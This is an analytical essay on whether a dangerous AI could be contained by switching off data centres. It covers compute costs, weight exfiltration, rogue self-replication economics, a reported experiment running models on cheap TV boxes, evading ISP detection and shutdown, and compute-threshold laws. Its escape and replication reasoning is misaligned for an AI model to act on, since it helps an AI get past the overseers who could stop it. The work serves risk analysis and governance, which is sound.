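Running these models takes at least one server. Models of similar ability that fit on a gaming card arrive only a little later. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best model a single card could run was 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on the science questions, seven months after OpenAI's o1 reached 75%. Epoch AI has not listed a newer estimate for gaming cards, and the frontier has advanced a lot since then, so the lag in late 2026 could be quite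 different.

### Where test scores flatter small models

Epoch AI measured a gaming-card lag of six to seven months on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but more than 12 months when people compared the models' answers and chose the one they preferred. Human preferences are also an imperfect measure, since people may reward style, but they are harder to prepare for than a published set of questions.

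Phi 4, a model with about 15 billion parameters that Microsoft released in December 2024, scored 57.5% on the science questions, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 49%. But in the comparisons by people, Phi 4 ranked below both GPT-4o and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had scored only 31% on the science questions. Someone judging by the test alone would have concluded that a gaming card could run a better model than GPT-4o.

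Larger open models also compare better with leading closed models on public tests than on broader measures. Kimi K2.6 scored 85.4% on a popular public test of programming, compared with 85.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Local AI Master. On Epoch AI's broader index, it was almost seven points behind GPT-5.5, which is close to the gap of about eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, probably because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Its four-month estimate also leaves out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

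These problems probably add months, not years, to the true lag. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry, dismissed the earlier Chinese model DeepSeek R1, saying nobody used it for valuable work. But by August 2026 it considered Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 "genuinely capable" of many of the programming and agent tasks that customers were paying Anthropic to do (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). The lag could be longer for dangerous autonomy than for programming, because autonomy requires judgement in unfamiliar situations, which public tests measure badly.

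### Why the best models may not get cheaper

The falling prices are for abilities that some model already had. The most capable model at any given time may cost as much to run as the one it replaced, or more.

*The Price of Progress* attributes much of the progress at the frontier to models that cost more to run. Moonshot AI's K3, for example, came out three months after K2.6 and has almost three times as many parameters, so the hardware for one copy of the company's best model went from 8 H100s to 24. Token prices for leading models have fallen slowly. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in late 2021, and the leading models of early 2024 cost $15 to $30. Over roughly the same period, the price of matching GPT-3 fell 300-fold. Newer models also use more tokens. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models' answers were getting five times longer each year.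 At that rate, the price per token would have to fall fivefold a year to keep the cost of an answer level.

Total spending is also rising very fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This only weakly supports the third premise, because the total covers training and a great many copies.

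High demand can still make a copy more expensive to run by raising the price of chips. Older chips normally get cheaper when newer ones arrive, but *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* reported that the rent for an H100 rose by nearly 40% in the months after October 2025, to about $2.35 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed the rise partly to demand for Anthropic's programming tools and for open models, and said this demand was also pushing up memory prices. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage can also mean that no chips are available at the advertised price, particularly for a new customer without a long contract.

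But if the price of a fixed ability otherwise falls five- to tenfold a year, a 40% rise in rent cancels only about two months of that decline. Supply is also growing, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter increasing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A shortage would have to be far more severe, and last for years, to keep an existing ability expensive.

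The third premise is therefore defensible for a brand-new model, but not for the same abilities a few years later. Suppose the first dangerously autonomous model has 32 trillion parameters and costs $1.3 million a month to run. If the cost of running a model with the same abilities fell fivefold a year, it would be about $250,000 a month after one year, $50,000 after two and $10,000 after three. If the cost fell tenfold a year, it would be about $13,000 a month after two years.

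The cost could easily fall more slowly than this projection assumes. The yearly rates come largely from the prices of companies that serve many customers at once, and from tests that tend to overstate the abilities of small models. Nobody has tried to compress the abilities of a 32-trillion-parameter model into a much smaller one, and some of them might be lost. But even if the cost fell only threefold a year, a copy would cost less than $50,000 a month to run after about three years.

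## What a model outside its developer's control could do with the hardware it can reach

Switching off a data centre stops a dangerous model only if there are no copies of its weights elsewhere. The fourth premise of the containment argument is that somebody would notice the model and could switch it off. This premise therefore depends on whether the weights can be copied out of the data centre and on what the model could then do with other people's hardware.

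### How weights leave a developer's control

A developer can publish a model's weights, as Moonshot AI and Z.ai do, or a thief can steal them. In self-exfiltration, the model itself copies its weights to computers its developer does not control. Even if a company trains a model that never tries to escape, a spy could steal it and set it to work unsupervised.

How far a model's weights have spread matters more for containment than how they got out. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a small group has the weights, though it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, it could be effectively impossible to prevent anyone from running the model. Developers also make many copies, because they train on many chips at once and save the weights repeatedly during training.

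A model can break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, without self-exfiltrating. It can do so over the internet while its weights stay in the developer's data centre, where the developer can still switch it off.

An AI agent could also spread without copying its model's weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on LessWrong, discusses agents that copy themselves to new computers but send their requests to a commercial model. Such an agent needs almost no hardware, but the company that runs the model can cut off its access. The post predicts that the distinction between these agents and agents that carry their own weights will gradually disappear as open-weight models improve, because the agents could then run a model of their own.

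### Surviving and doing large-scale harm

A model can survive outside its developer's control on very little hardware. Running one copy of Kimi K2.6 takes a server that rents for about $20,000 a month. The weights can also be stored on a disk without any chips, though someone or something would then have to start the model again.

Large-scale harm usually takes more hardware than survival does. Barnett points out that some models might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause such harm. An AI trying to overwhelm its opponents would need to run many fast copies of itself or build a better successor, and both take a lot of hardware. The exception is a plan that depends on only a few critical tasks, which a handful of chips could do slowly.

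Shutting down servers could be a way to delete every copy of an AI or to limit what it can do, and people who write about the danger often don't distinguish these goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can reliably copy itself to new computers. That seems right for deleting every copy, but each server that people take away from the AI still helps limit what it can do.

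### METR's threat model and the cost of growing

Researchers use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI's ability to spread and keep itself running without human help. In 2024, METR published a model, called "rogue replication", of how such an AI might become a threat. According to Barnett's summary, the AI would be able to acquire computing power, copy its weights to new servers, and adapt to obstacles such as attempts to shut it down.

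Black, Stickland and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, divided replication into four separate skills: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing copies on new computers and keeping them running for long periods. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks covering these skills. The models succeeded at many parts of replication and were improving rapidly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. Those results date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

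Money connects the steps, because an AI that earns more than its hardware costs can pay for more hardware. Suppose an AI starts with one rented server and spends everything it earns on the next month's rent. If each server earns r and costs c a month, the number of servers after t months is

N = (r/c)^t

If each server rents for $20,000 a month and earns $30,000, the AI would have about 1,000 servers after 17 months. If each earned $19,000, it could not pay the second month's rent. So the threat depends heavily on whether income is slightly above or slightly below the cost of hardware. A server with eight H100s has room for about 17 copies of K2.6, so each copy may need to earn only about $1,200 a month to cover the rent, less than many people earn working from home.

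There is little sign so far that models can earn even that. Claude Opus 4.7 made no money when METR tested it, but it had only four days, which isn't long to start a business. A rogue AI might also steal money instead of earning it.

Spending the money could be harder than getting it. Online fraud is difficult to prevent, but renting a server means dealing with a company that can ask who the customer is and cut off anyone suspicious. Preventing all such rentals would be hard, because many companies rent out servers with eight chips and an AI could pay people to sign the contracts. Still, a growing number of copies would need more and more contracts, and each would give somebody another chance to notice. Governments would probably also watch chip sales more closely once they knew such an AI existed.

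What the AI could do also depends on its share of the world's chips. A thousand servers hold 8,000 H100s, equal to 0.4% of the computing power Broadcom alone shipped in the third quarter of 2026. An AI with that much hardware could run about 17,000 copies of K2.6, enough to do a great deal of damage, but its opponents could run far more copies of better models.

Several security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that large models could spread unnoticed, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One said that self-replication was "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos because of the resources it would take. This is a good reason to doubt that a very large model could spread between offices like an ordinary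 computer worm. It applies less to an AI that has to move its weights only once, to a rented server. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer.

### Anthropic's experiment with television boxes

An AI without money could try to take over poorly protected hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied the cheapest kind, internet-connected household devices. Both researchers belong to the Anthropic group that tests models for dangerous abilities.

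The group bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each, according to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), a blog post about the study. Each box has only 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the 26-billion-parameter model the group wanted to run. So they gave each box a slice of the model, and each box passed its results to the next. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes, and a reasoning model's 20,000-token answer takes 14 hours.

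To judge what a large number of such devices could do, the study used the Kimwolf botnet, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. At 15 boxes per copy, two million boxes would run about 133,000 copies of the model. The boxes' total computing power would equal about 40 H100s, according to *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Anyone can rent 40 H100s for about $100,000 a month at the median price.

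Even that figure overstates how useful the boxes are for running a model. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second in total. The model uses about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations, so this output requires about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what a single H100 does at 40% of its peak. Much of the boxes' capacity goes unused because each box has to wait for the one before it.

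The spread would also be slow. Zhou and Freeman expect each doubling in the number of copies to take days. 爱范儿 reports their estimate that a 9-billion-parameter model running at the boxes' speed would need 28 to 51 hours to set up one new copy. If every attempt worked and nobody interfered, going from one copy to 133,000 would take 17 doublings, or about three to five weeks. Real attempts would often fail, and each new copy would need several more devices.

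The researchers also tested replication itself. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process, while models of up to 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. These tests were easier than replicating in the real world. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some of the security steps. According to Saxton, the researchers call their results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

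The obstacle is that no model small enough to run on the devices is capable of the whole process. Saxton saw the same problem on a smaller scale when he put a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls some of his home's devices. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read. He told it to control only three listed devices and refuse all other requests, but when he asked for the garage light, which was not on the list, it produced a command to switch it on. A model four times the size would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. This was one evening's test with six prompts, so it is only an illustration, but an AI that makes such mistakes would have trouble staying hidden.

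Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small models able to replicate themselves may be possible soon after. According to 爱范儿, the forecast assumes that small models gain 13.7 points a year on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The forecast may be too early, because small models tend to do better on tests than in use, and because matching GLM-5.2 would show only that a small model could pass the simplified version of the task. But neither reason suggests a delay of many years.

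### Cleaning up infected devices

A replicator of this kind would be hard to shut down because, as Zhou and Freeman point out, there is no central place to switch it off. The owners of the devices, or their internet providers, would have to clean them up one by one.

Defenders can miss some copies as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear. To spread, the model has to send gigabytes of weights to each new group of devices, and a model divided among several homes sends data between them constantly. Internet providers can look for this traffic. 爱范儿 cites research on providers that cut infected customers off from most of the internet. Within 14 days, 92% of the infections were gone if the provider also notified the customers, and 74% if it did not.

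At a steady rate, removing 92% in 14 days halves the number of infected devices about every four days. That would shrink a population of copies that doubles every five days, but not one that doubles every two. The comparison also assumes that providers can tell which customers have infected devices, and that an AI would not change its behaviour to avoid detection, which ordinary malware can't work out how to do for itself.

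### Training a successor on scarce hardware

Scarce hardware limits an AI most when it tries to train a more capable successor. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each H100, a training run of C FLOP on n chips takes

t = C / (n × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

With the equivalent of 40 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 200 years, and a run of 10²⁴ about two years. The table compares this with larger numbers of chips, at the median rental price.

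| Chips | Rent per month | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 H100s (or two million hijacked boxes) | $100,000 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 400 H100s | $1 million | 10 weeks | 20 years |
| 4,000 H100s | $10 million | 1 week | 2 years |
| 35,000 H100s | $87 million | 20 hours | 12 weeks |

For hijacked boxes, the times in the first row are far too short because they leave out network transfer time. In ordinary training, groups of machines exchange their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a 26-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits, each group must send about 52 GB. If 15 homes split that upload at 20 megabits a second each, one exchange would take about 23 minutes, and a large run has tens of thousands of steps or more. Training also takes several times as much memory as running the model, so 15 boxes would not be enough.

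Researchers are working on ways to train models with less frequent communication between machines, and Barnett expects this to make scattered hardware more useful. He suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic such training creates, though a competent opponent might be able to disguise it.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* reports a prediction from Anthropic's research arm that once models can fully improve themselves, the pace of progress will depend almost entirely on available compute. If so, an AI with 40 H100s would soon fall far behind, since the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list has at least 35,000 times as much computing power.

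An AI outside its developer's control could improve the model it already has, which can take much less compute than training a successor from scratch. If Ord's estimate for the first reasoning models holds, adding reasoning takes about 1% of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about 10²² FLOP, which 40 H100s in one place could do in a week.

An AI could also wait for better methods before it starts training. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, and the AI can use the methods that cause the fall, an AI with 40 H100s would finish soonest by waiting more than two and a half years to start. Waiting and training together would take about three years, instead of 200 if it started immediately. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, they would take about six years.

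An escaped AI could most easily get a better model by downloading one. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones, so an AI with 40 H100s would get more from other people's training runs than from its own. It would still need enough memory to run the new model, and if it had its own aims, it would have to train them into that model, which might not work. Scarce hardware therefore stops an escaped AI from leading the field but not from keeping up with open-weight models.

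### An AI that buys, rents or receives data-centre capacity

These limits weaken if the AI can get proper chips. At the median price, renting the computing power for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.4 million, and for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about $235 million. A successful criminal gang could afford the smaller sum. The larger run is not impossible, but the AI would need thousands of chips in one place for two years, and a seller would want to know a lot about such a large customer. Chips are also in short supply, so new customers may struggle to get any.

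Running copies of a model is much easier than training one. For $1 million a month, an AI could rent 50 servers with 400 H100s in total and run about 850 copies of K2.6, each far faster than the copy on the television boxes. It could rent just a few servers from each seller. Investigators would then have to find many small, ordinary-looking accounts, which might not be at the largest data centres.

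Running at this speed on rented servers would make the AI easier to stop, because every rented server has an owner who has a record of the customer and can turn the server off. Hijacked household devices have no central owner, but even two million of them are too slow for most tasks that require speed. A defender of the containment argument can fairly say that an AI has to choose between powerful hardware and hardware that is hard to switch off.

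An AI doesn't face this choice if the owner of a data centre wants it to run. A government might steal a model's weights and run them on its own chips, or a company might host an AI because the AI makes money. Barnett notes that states may hold large numbers of AI chips in military data centres and be unwilling to let anyone track them. An AI in one of those data centres would have plenty of fast hardware, and only its host could turn it off. Containment would then depend on the host realising that the AI was dangerous and being willing to give it up.

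### Last-resort ways to stop an AI that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers what a government could do if an AI had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It is a preliminary look at three extreme measures that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice.

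One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a wide area. *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, a summary for investors, points out that this could provoke nuclear retaliation. Barnett notes that some data centres are shielded against such pulses, so it might not work. People in the affected area would also lose the electronics they depend on.

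Another option is to shut down the global internet. According to the investors' summary, a complete shutdown is nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences, because the network has no single centre. A shutdown would stop a model divided among devices in different homes, but one that fits on a single server could keep running, although it would lose contact with its other copies and most of its targets. The shutdown wouldn't delete any copies, so people would have to remove them before reconnecting the machines.

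The remaining measure is to release a specialised AI that hunts down the copies. It could cause less collateral damage than a nuclear explosion or an internet shutdown, but it might become a new threat that nobody controls. It would also have to get into the computers where the copies run, including those of governments that might treat the intrusion as an attack.

All three would be far more destructive than turning off a data centre, and none is sure to succeed. That makes it much more valuable to catch a dangerous model early, while it has few copies and the hardware's owners can still be found.

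Officials would also need to know who or what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker was one of the participants' main needs. An attack by an escaped AI might look much like an attack by a foreign government using AI, and a government that mistook one for the other could retaliate against an uninvolved country.

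## Laws and treaties that rely on AI needing many chips

The fourth premise, that somebody would notice a dangerous model and could switch it off, is most likely to hold while the model is still inside a large data centre, because the hardware is in one place and has a known owner. Even then, somebody has to know what the chips are doing and have the authority to stop them. Several laws use training compute to decide which models officials should know about, and a proposed treaty would use it to decide which models anyone may train.

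### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why compute is attractive to regulators. Chips can't be copied the way a training method or a file of weights can. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can stop companies from selling advanced chips to particular buyers. Officials can also measure compute much more easily than the quality of an algorithm.

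A few factories make almost all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Governments that wanted to track new chips would therefore have few places to watch. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than tracking those already sold. A different way of making chips could change that, but he notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

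Companies that rent out data centres already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. Ansari describes software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a customer divides training among several companies.

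These facts make control possible, but somebody still has to act on them. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and none had an independent technical way to check them. Chips that securely counted their own operations would provide one. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and that the chips would then take another four years to become common enough. At the rates given earlier, the compute needed for a particular ability falls a hundredfold in one to four years, so the checks might arrive after much smaller developers had caught up.

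### Laws based on compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model. At the chip speeds used earlier, 2,900 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and 29,000 would reach 10²⁶.

| Law | Date and status | Trigger | How fine-tuning counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No specific rule | Report to the federal government |
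| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; these duties apply from August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission; no revenue test | Included in the developer's total; another company takes on duties if it adds over a third of the original compute | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Included in the total | Publish safety frameworks and reports; report incidents within 15 days |
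| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Same as California | Included in the total | Similar to California, but report incidents within 72 hours; large developers also register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California | Included in the total | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit for large developers |

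The revoked US order came closest to tracking where chips were. It required companies to report the location of any cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, and cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models. The other laws in the table regulate models and their developers, so they are much less useful for finding undeclared training runs.

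EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", the law's term for the most serious category. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

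Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, is harder to regulate because someone other than the original developer may do it. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, that person becomes responsible as a provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute. If the original compute of a systemic-risk model is unknown, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. Ord estimates that adding reasoning takes only about 1% of the original compute. A company could therefore download an open-weight model, make it considerably more capable by adding reasoning, and stay far below the limit.

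The three state laws count training compute in nearly the same way. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same rule. Developers therefore can't avoid the threshold by moving work from pretraining to later stages. But the California and New York laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so a company that adds a little training to somebody else's model seems to fall outside the definition.

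Under all three laws, any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York originally defined large developers by compute. The amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor had complained that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

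*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring outside audits. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and can see unredacted documents. The audits will be a real check on what companies report about themselves, but they do not begin until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their most advanced models in all three states.

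### What the state laws would miss

Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so they are not frontier models under the state definitions. Anthropic still has duties under these laws if any of its other models exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, but the duty to report incidents covers only the models above that threshold. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below even the EU's threshold.

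The definition of an incident is also narrow. All three states list "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", and they apply the same condition to stolen or leaked weights. Suppose a model copied itself to another company's servers and hurt nobody. Its developer would have to report this only if the damage was catastrophic, or if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. For the fourth premise, officials would most need to hear about an escape that has not yet hurt anyone.

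The state laws also don't give officials a way to switch a model off. They rely on disclosure and fines. The bill that followed the Hugging Face break-in would create an emergency shutdown power, but it is not law. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to withdraw a model from the market. That could keep customers from using the model, but the developer could still run it in a data centre outside the EU.

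### Whether thresholds find the right models

In 2024, AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use training compute thresholds as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what precautions the developer must take. Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, and outsiders can partly check that figure against hardware records. Because compute is expensive, the rules also fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

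Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year that the link between compute and risk is too unreliable to base thresholds on. Small models often outperform larger ones, and better data or techniques can raise a model's abilities without more training compute. She also saw no clear scientific basis for setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and expected any fixed number to become outdated quickly.

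*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, answered her objections one by one. Heim was one of its four authors, so it is not an independent endorsement of his view. The study accepted that smaller models will gain abilities that once took more compute, but replied that the Commission can designate those models individually. This works only if the Commission finds out about them, which the threshold was supposed to ensure.

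Their answer on measurement is stronger. A developer can calculate training compute from the chips it used and how long they ran, or from the model's parameters and data. The two results usually agree within a factor of two, so regulators could ask for both and investigate if they differed by more than a factor of ten. But a dishonest developer could falsify both. Checking them against cloud companies' records would often require help from other countries, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

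Erben and colleagues worried that EU regulators would have too many models to examine. Their projections of how many models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. They recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, even though experts and EU governments had urged one.

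McCandlish's figures suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have been a mistake, since the presumption would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Another option in the study, a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on Grok 4), would have done better. But it might still have missed the Claude models that took much less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

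Much of the disagreement over thresholds arises because people want them to do two different jobs. A threshold meant to find the newest and most capable models should rise as training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve. If training a dangerously autonomous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would catch the first such models, but after about two years developers could train one without crossing it.

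In June 2025, the expert group that advised California's governor concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) that regulators should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an initial filter. The group found it more promising in principle to test models for dangerous abilities and measure how widely people use them. But regulators can test abilities only after training and measure use only after release, which is too late for a model dangerous enough to escape during testing.

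They also warned against using ordinary measures of company size to decide which developers to regulate, because small companies can build influential and risky models. They gave DeepSeek as an example. Three months later, California enacted a law that reserves its strongest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue. Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, beginning by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

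Heim and Koessler's more modest position has held up better than the laws that use thresholds as a boundary. At any one time, compute is still a partial guide to capability, as Ruiloba Portilla's results show. But Hooker was right that a fixed threshold would not reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones, and models below 10²⁶ FLOP are now capable enough for this to matter.

### Rules for running a model

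A model trained below a threshold can also become more capable when its operator gives it more computing power at run time (inference). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) examined the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that none of them imposes a duty tied to inference.

The survey did not cover the state laws, which do require large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. But those duties also depend on training compute. None of the three laws applies to a model just because someone runs it with a thousand times the usual compute.

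Regulators could do more with existing technology. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. However, Ansari assumed that the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable state running a model itself, and the ratings do not cover people running downloaded weights on their own hardware. Inference rules could therefore help authorities notice a dangerous model at a large cloud company, but would do little about one on a privately owned server.

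### A treaty with much lower limits

Scher, Barnett and two colleagues proposed much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The US and China would lead a coalition of countries in banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, for existing models, further training above 10²³ FLOP. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move the chips to monitored data centres. The countries would track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the limits less effective, and check one another's compliance.

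These limits are very low. The ban on training would start at one five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4, and training DeepSeek's V3 would have been illegal. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, and at 40% of their peak speed they would take about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low mainly to leave a margin for better training methods. It does not imply that 10²⁴ FLOP is already enough for a catastrophe, since Barnett would let people keep using today's models, some of which took hundreds of times as much compute. A model trained at the limit could match Grok 4 only after efficiency had improved 500-fold, which would take almost six years if efficiency tripled every year and less than three if it grew tenfold every year. The proposal restricts research to make that margin last longer.

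The proposal is still hard to reconcile with the first premise. If dangerous autonomy took a thousand times Grok 4's training compute, a ban starting at 10²⁴ FLOP would be 500,000 times stricter than necessary with today's methods. Judging by this threshold, some of the people most worried about AI think the requirement could be far lower, or could fall far enough during the life of a treaty, but their belief is not a measurement of how much compute a dangerous model needs.

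The chip limit also reflects how little hardware it takes to run a model. A cluster of 16 H100s is exempt from monitoring but could run Kimi K2.6, which needs only eight. If a model of that size were dangerous, the treaty would have to cover much smaller clusters, and Barnett thinks containing the model might then be prohibitively difficult. The plan therefore depends on preventing anyone from training such a model.

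### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, examines what could make a treaty like this unworkable. One danger is the spread of chips. Smuggled chips leave few official records, and a government that expects a ban might stockpile chips. Most AI chips are in US data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Even if the big data centres keep most of the world's computing power, there could eventually be enough chips elsewhere for a large secret training run.

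Another danger is distributed training, in which many small sites train one model together. Five sites with 16 H100s each could do 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and 500 sites could do 10²⁶. The difficulty is communication, as with the hijacked television boxes. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might have 90 billion parameters, so one exchange of 16-bit adjustments between sites would send 180 GB, which takes 24 minutes at one gigabit per second. The five sites would need only about 68 seconds to compute a training step of 4 million tokens. If they exchanged adjustments after every step, the year of training would take more than 20 years.

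Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then share only the overall change. With one exchange every 500 steps, the sites would compute for more than nine hours between exchanges, and communication would add only about 4% to the total time. Training this way may produce a somewhat worse model for the same compute, but it saves a great deal of time.

Governments could respond by limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.4 TB for this model, which is slightly more than 16 H100s provide. But the developer could train a smaller model on more text. Governments could also monitor smaller clusters, which would make enforcement more intrusive, or ask intelligence agencies to look for secret training networks.

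Barnett calls both the spread of chips and distributed training difficult to reverse. He reserves "almost impossible" for these developments:

- continued algorithmic progress
- new, more efficient kinds of AI, and inference scaling
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model's weights
- the release of an AI that can operate and spread without human help

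The distinction makes sense, because governments can find and confiscate chips but cannot make people forget a method or prove that every copy of a file is gone. Two of the ratings are less clear, because Barnett writes elsewhere in the paper that widespread proliferation of chips "might be effectively irreversible", and distributed training is also a set of methods that nobody can unlearn. He may consider distributed training less serious because governments could still monitor smaller clusters.

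These dangers also worsen one another. Each improvement in algorithms means governments have to find smaller clusters, which is harder if they have already lost track of many chips. An AI that could automate AI research would undermine restrictions on human researchers, and it could improve algorithms without a large training run of its own.

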